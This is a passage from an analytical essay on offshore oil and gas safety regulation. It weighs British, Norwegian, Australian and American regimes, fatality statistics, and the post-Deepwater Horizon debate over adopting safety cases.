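However, NOPSA did scrutinise documents before accepting them. In 2010–11 companies submitted 282 safety cases, well plans and similar documents, of which NOPSA rejected 26 and asked for more information on 97. Enforcement after acceptance looked weaker. That year NOPSA issued 50 notices requiring improvements and nine prohibiting an activity, and sent one case to prosecutors. It had never withdrawn its acceptance of a safety case. The maximum fine for breaching a safety duty offshore was A$110,000, compared with A$3 million under the model law for other workplaces. Inspectors could prohibit an activity only to remove an immediate threat, a restriction that the Montara commission thought unnecessary.

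Parliament later added enforcement tools, and the 2015 panel considered the new set adequate. Some people outside the industry still told Deloitte that NOPSEMA prosecuted too rarely. Deloitte thought these critics could not see most of the regulator's work, but it also recommended a law that would let NOPSEMA prosecute company officers who failed to exercise due diligence. Deloitte found that only the well integrity team appeared short of staff. NOPSA had been given responsibility for well integrity because of Montara.

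### Britain: what inspectors found behind accepted safety cases

The British evidence relates most directly to the safety case, because every installation needed an accepted safety case to operate. From 2004 to 2007 HSE ran Key Programme 3, which inspected how companies maintained the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents, much of it on ageing platforms. Inspectors visited nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total. This sample was far more representative of the industry than Norway's four cases.

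In its 2007 report on the programme, HSE said that performance varied widely, even between installations run by the same company. The main structures were generally in good condition, but maintenance of safety-critical equipment had fallen behind on some installations, and senior managers were not making good use of the information they had about the condition of their plant. Companies often defended run-down equipment by saying it was not safety-critical. HSE thought many of them had not understood how its deterioration could affect safety-critical equipment.

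More than a decade after the regime began, accepted safety cases had not ensured that companies kept their plant in good order. To the regime's credit, its own inspectors discovered this through on-site inspections.

*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the American commission on Deepwater Horizon, describes a near miss in the North Sea. On 23 December 2009, an experienced crew on Sedco 711, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, was replacing the heavy drilling mud in a well with seawater. The mud's weight had been holding back the oil and gas, but the crew had tested the barrier below and believed it was sound. The barrier failed, and mud spewed onto the rig floor before the crew shut the well. The incident can be read as a failure of the controls that the safety case was supposed to secure, or as a success for the last of them, shutting the well. A single incident does not favour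 either reading.

After Deepwater Horizon, the British government asked an independent panel under Geoffrey Maitland, a professor of energy engineering at Imperial College London, to review Britain's offshore rules. In *Offshore Oil and Gas in the UK* (2011), the panel endorsed the goal-setting regime and recommended improvements within it, including better learning from incidents. This expert judgement is some evidence against the idea that the regime was fundamentally unsound, but the panel did not measure how many accidents the regime had prevented.

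### Which faults recur

The most common fault is that regulators rely too much on companies' documents and assurances. Havtil accepted Eni's assurances about Goliat, the Northern Territory approved plans for a well that it hardly supervised, and British platforms with accepted safety cases had neglected equipment. Maintenance was poor both at Mongstad, which had no safety case, and on North Sea platforms that had one. These problems evidently occur even with a safety case, so the lack of one does not explain them. Inspectors who visit the plant and return to check whether the company has made repairs would help under any of the three regimes.

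Other faults are limited to one or two of the countries. Australia was the only one where a major blowout exposed a division between the regulator of the rig and the regulator of the well. Overlong safety cases are a complaint in Britain and Australia, but not in Norway, which doesn't require them. Enforcement was a problem in Australia, where NOPSA lacked some of the powers it needed, and in Norway, where Havtil never used its power to fine companies.

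## Comparisons between countries and the American debate after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and gas from the well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig working on it. Eleven men died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama set up a commission to investigate, and its January 2011 report compared American offshore safety with Europe's.

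### Death rates in American and European waters

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, found that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate in American waters, per hour worked. Its chart used three sets of data. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011) gives the ratios:

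- drilling contractors' association, 2004–09: the American rate was five times Europe's
- oil and gas producers' association, 2004–09: the North American rate was nearly four times Europe's
- offshore regulators' forum, 2007–09: the American rate was eight times that of Britain, Norway and the Netherlands combined

The Commission pointed out that many of the same companies worked on both sides of the Atlantic, and concluded that the difference came from "differing cultures and regulatory systems" and not from the nature of the business. That is a fair argument against blaming the companies alone, but culture and regulation are separate causes, and the companies ran different kinds of installation in the two places. Oil & Gas Journal, which favoured looking closely at the European approach, noted that installations in the Gulf were smaller and more numerous, that boat traffic was heavier,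 and that workers transferred between installations many times more often. A safety case would not remove the risk of death that comes with each transfer.

The ratios also rest on few deaths. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, reproduces the drilling contractors' figures for the last three years of the period. Added together, they look like this:

| Drilling contractors, 2007–09 | American waters | European waters |
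|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Injuries causing days off work | 108 | 171 |
| Injuries leading to restricted work | 237 | 109 |
| All recordable injuries and deaths | 651 | 505 |

One more death in Europe would have halved the ratio. Even if the risk per hour had been identical, there would have been about a one in eight chance that at least five of the six deaths occurred in American waters. The Commission's six-year figures are more reliable, and all three sources show a difference in the same direction, so American waters probably were more dangerous, though it is uncertain by how much.

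Whether Europe or the United States has the better injury record depends on which injuries are counted. Europe had the higher rate of injuries causing days off work in all three years, and Steinzor uses this to question whether British regulation is superior. But American contractors recorded far more injuries as restricted work, where the employee stays on with lighter duties. Europe's rate for all recordable injuries and deaths combined was about 17% lower. The most likely explanation is that the two industries classify similar injuries differently. The figures are also reported voluntarily and unaudited, as Steinzor acknowledges.

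Regulators' injury data are also hard to compare between countries. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, compares Norway with the United States for 2007 to 2009 and finds fewer deaths per hour worked in Norway but about twice as many reported injuries. He attributes this to reporting practices, which strongly affect injury rates, whereas deaths are harder to miss. If this plausible explanation is right, neither country's injury rate is enough to judge how well its regulator works.

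Even a death rate depends on a reliable count of hours worked. Companies apparently reported their hours to the American regulator inconsistently or incompletely before 2010, according to *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), part of a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. If hours were missing but deaths were not, the official American rate was too high. This could help explain why the regulators' data show the largest gap of the three.

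The more basic difficulty is that these were mostly ordinary workplace deaths, and the period ends before Macondo. BP's experience shows how misleading such figures can be. The company reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its recent safety record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent before the Macondo disaster. In 2003, a corroded gas line ruptured on its Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea, which was under a safety case regime, and flooded the platform with methane. The gas happened not to ignite, and BP admitted breaking the law.

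Precursor events are better evidence. In the regulators' data for 2007 to 2009, Hopkins found that losses of well control were less likely in Norway than in the United States, as were collisions and fires. He took this to demonstrate that Norway controlled major accident risk better, but that conclusion is too strong for three years of data from different kinds of installation. Like other Norwegian evidence, the comparison supports goal-setting more than safety cases, although Hopkins calls the Norwegian system "essentially" a safety case regime.

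### The case for adoption

The Commission recommended that the Interior Department develop an approach for individual facilities "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". Its best argument was based on the Macondo blowout rather than the death rates. The United States had no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or testing the cement, and none on the negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well stays sealed when the crew reduces the pressure inside it. A company could therefore comply with the rules without showing anyone that its well would hold. At Macondo, Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

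The government could have fixed this gap by writing the missing rules. The Commission doubted that it would do so in time, partly because the Interior Department relied on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. Industry officials told the Commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The institute had also spent years resisting a requirement for companies to have a safety management system. But a senior Shell executive and the drilling contractors' association told the Commission they preferred safety cases.

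In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, argued that the management systems required after Macondo still fell short. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) summarises the Board's argument that companies could concentrate on completing the required activities instead of reducing risk, and that the regulator could not make them act on new knowledge until it had changed its rules, which might take years. HSE in Britain can use an administrative decision to revise what it considers good practice. The Board wanted an explicit duty to reduce risk to ALARP, more proactive inspection and direct obligations on contractors.

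Hopkins (2015), in *The Need for a General Duty of Care*, illustrates what an ALARP duty would add with the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The American workplace safety agency later tried to make BP bring its existing relief valves up to an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most American refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins argues that under an ALARP duty the dispute would have been about whether BP had done all it reasonably could, so BP could not have relied on the standard being only a recommendation. He is right about that, but BP's argument that most refineries did not meet the standard might survive, because a court may judge what is reasonable by the industry's usual practice even if that practice is poor.

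American offshore law did contain a general duty to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards". Hopkins thinks this duty is useless because it is too strict. A blowout is a recognised hazard on any drilling rig, and no company can remove it entirely. Nobody suggested prosecuting BP under the provision after Macondo.

### Steinzor's case against, and the replies

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, agreed that American regulation had failed but thought the safety case was the wrong remedy. She objected first to its secrecy. In Britain, only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative may see the whole document. American pollution permits are public, which lets outsiders check both the company and the regulator.

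Safety cases don't have to be secret, however. Congress could require companies to publish theirs with commercially sensitive or security details removed, but companies might then write less frankly about their weaknesses. American regulators have faced the same trade-off with SafeOCS, the national system for reporting offshore incidents and equipment failures. To encourage companies to report, SafeOCS protects their data from disclosure. Even so, government statisticians estimated that more than 41% of failures of certain production safety valves went unreported to SafeOCS in 2020, although companies were required to report them.

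Steinzor also objects to how much risk Britain lets companies impose on workers. She cites the limit of a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year and says that companies need spend no more than £1 million, then about $1.58 million, to save a life. She compares this with the $8.8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency used. But as she notes elsewhere in the article, HSE's guidance multiplies the £1 million by at least six, which brings it to at least £6 million, or about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

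Her point about the ceiling is stronger than she makes it sound. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 44 in 1,000 over a 45-year career. The highest figure she cites from the American workplace agency's table of risks remaining under its chemical limits is 10 in 1,000 over the same period, for benzene. The ceiling is high, although the ALARP duty means it isn't the target.

Hopkins responds to the worry that companies set their own acceptable risk by arguing that ALARP has increasingly come to mean following good industry practice. If the rest of the industry takes a precaution, a company can't reject it simply by calculating that it costs too much. This answers the objection only if the industry's practice is safe enough. In Britain, HSE decides what counts as good practice after discussion with employers, unions and others, and can reject a weak standard. An American regulator that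 took its definition of good practice from the American Petroleum Institute would bring back the problem the Commission had complained about.

Steinzor's most practical objection was about staffing. The American regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities in the Gulf, and she predicted that Congress would not pay for many more. Hopkins himself had written, in his earlier explanation of safety cases, that the initial review could become a rubber stamp without expert staff, and that regulators would have to pay such staff much more than they usually did.

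Her prediction was too pessimistic about staff numbers. Since 2012 Congress has provided money to nearly double the number of inspectors in the Gulf, while the number of production platforms has fallen by more than half, from 3,557 at the start of 2010 to 1,684 at the start of 2022. But the National Academies reported that the American regulator had too few staff with skills beyond wells and equipment, and that at least 12 specialists may spend several months on a British safety case. The United States could start by requiring safety cases in deep water, where a blowout would be worst. Only 73 of the platforms standing in 2022 were in more than 500 feet of water.

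Steinzor instead wanted mandatory fail-safe technology, training in its use, and heavier civil and criminal liability. She doubted that long documents changed behaviour offshore. She cited HSE's inspections of ageing platforms, which found some failure in 64% of tests of the ventilation systems meant to keep gas and smoke out of workers' refuges.

Those failures do not justify relying on equipment rules alone, because mandatory equipment needs maintenance too. The Deepwater Horizon had a blowout preventer, a fail-safe device that every offshore well must have, and it failed. American law already required the "best available and safest technologies" that were economically feasible. The National Academies point out that this requirement covers failures of equipment but not of management, and that the regulator normally presumes a company meets it by following existing rules. A country can require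 both fail-safe devices and a safety case.

### The cost-benefit test

A safety case rule would also have had to pass an economic test. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in January 2011, an agency could propose a regulation only after determining, with reasons, that its benefits justified its costs. The order allowed for benefits that are hard to quantify, and agencies could also consider values such as fairness and human dignity. A White House office reviewed the agencies' work.

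Hopkins thought a convincing numerical case was impossible, and the European Commission's attempt to make one supports his view. When the Commission proposed safety cases for the whole European Union, its economists assumed that they would halve the cost of major accidents in countries without them, because British injury and death rates had fallen by 50% after 1992. Hopkins called this estimate largely a guess, since injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions. He accepted that serious British leaks had also fallen by at least half, but concluded only that the risk of major accidents had probably fallen somewhat.

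He therefore offered three arguments that do not need an estimate of the benefit:

- Polluters should pay to prevent accidents whose full cost nobody can calculate afterwards.
- Society suffers more from a hundred deaths in one disaster than from a hundred separate deaths.
- Major accidents often result from corporate negligence, which can be criminal, and governments don't ask whether preventing crime is profitable.

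The second bears most directly on the calculation. At $10 million a life, the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha would cost $1.67 billion, far less than the $40 billion Hopkins gives for an environmental disaster like Macondo. Some risk analysts square the number of deaths as a rule of thumb, which would raise the figure to about $279 billion. Hopkins says he isn't recommending that rule, and it would be a poor basis for regulation because the choice of exponent determines the result.

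The other two arguments are circular. Making polluters pay determines who bears the cost of a safety case, but doesn't show that it prevents more accidents than another rule would. Treating accidents as crimes doesn't show this either. Hopkins himself makes the first argument conditional on safety cases being the best form of regulation.

He is more persuasive on costs. The new American rules already required companies to analyse their hazards, so a safety case would add little work for those doing it properly. It would cost more for companies that were neglecting this work, which are the ones the rule is meant to change. By the same reasoning, though, the careful companies would gain little from it.

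Instead of estimating the benefit of safety cases, an agency could calculate how large it would have to be to cover their cost. Suppose, for illustration, that safety cases cost the industry and the regulator an extra $200 million a year. They would break even if they cut the yearly probability of a $40 billion disaster by half a percentage point, say from 2% to 1.5%. Officials would still have to judge whether a reduction of that size was likely, but they would not have to assume that the risk would halve.

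### What the United States and Europe chose

The United States did not adopt the safety case. In October 2010, before the Commission had reported, the Interior Department required companies to introduce safety and environmental management systems (SEMS), based on an American Petroleum Institute standard that had been voluntary. Companies must analyse hazards, write operating procedures and manage changes to their plant. Under a later rule, independent auditors check these systems every three years. The Commission described SEMS as the approach that Britain calls the safety case, but this was wrong on the main point, because companies can begin work without the government accepting their SEMS.

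The largest gap is in the regulation of contractors, who do at least 80% of the work offshore. The regulator cannot require them to have a SEMS and can only consider their performance when it assesses the operator. North Sea regulators can act against contractors directly. The gap matters because one cause of the Macondo accident, which prompted the reform, was poor communication among BP and its contractors Transocean and Halliburton about the risks of their decisions.

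Other American rules moved closer to Britain's. In 2016 the regulator, by then called the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, told companies to use engineering practices that reduce risk to "the lowest level practicable", a standard similar to ALARP. This requirement is in the general part of the regulations, but as of 2022 the bureau had not said how it might apply to SEMS. Since 1995, companies producing oil in deep water had also needed approval for a plan that explains their design and its risks.

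The National Academies describe these deepwater plans as similar to safety cases and notably successful. From 1995 to 2013 the regulator approved 1,271 of them for 410 projects, with one death and no significant spill. That record evidently excludes Macondo, which was an exploration well, while the plans cover production. It shows that American officials can run this kind of process, but not that the process would have prevented the blowout.

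Unlike the United States, the European Union passed a directive in 2013 that followed the North Sea approach. Britain put it into effect through regulations in 2015, but it had already required safety cases for two decades.

### Is there a usable comparison?

In 2023 an expert committee of the National Academies judged that the American reforms had collectively reduced risk, although companies had carried them out unevenly. But it found that incident figures could not establish a trend in major accident risk over the decade. Auditors found an average of 11 deficiencies in the safety and environmental management systems (SEMS) of companies in shallow water, compared with five in deep water. About half of all deficiencies came from failing to follow documented policies and procedures consistently.

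The incident figures for 2009 to 2021 show why a trend is hard to find. American waters had one death a year from 2014 to 2018, six in 2019, six in 2020 (two of them not work-related) and two in 2021. Losses of well control fell from nine in 2013 to none in 2017 and rose to four in 2021. Companies were drilling much less by then, so the rate relative to drilling activity was almost twice that of 2013. As with Norway's precursor events, the trend changed while the main requirement, in this case SEMS, stayed in force.

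The different choices made by the United States and Europe make a poor natural experiment. The United States changed its regulator, well rules and inspections along with SEMS, and companies removed more than half of their platforms. Reporting of working hours also improved at about the same time, which makes rates before and after 2010 hard to compare. In Europe, the largest offshore industries were already under safety cases or Norwegian goal-setting, so the directive changed little for them.

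Countries that had no safety case regime before the directive would provide a better test. Researchers could compare leaks and losses of well control there before and after the change, using the same definitions and similar installations, with American waters as a control. But many of those countries have small offshore industries, so even a real improvement might be hard to detect.
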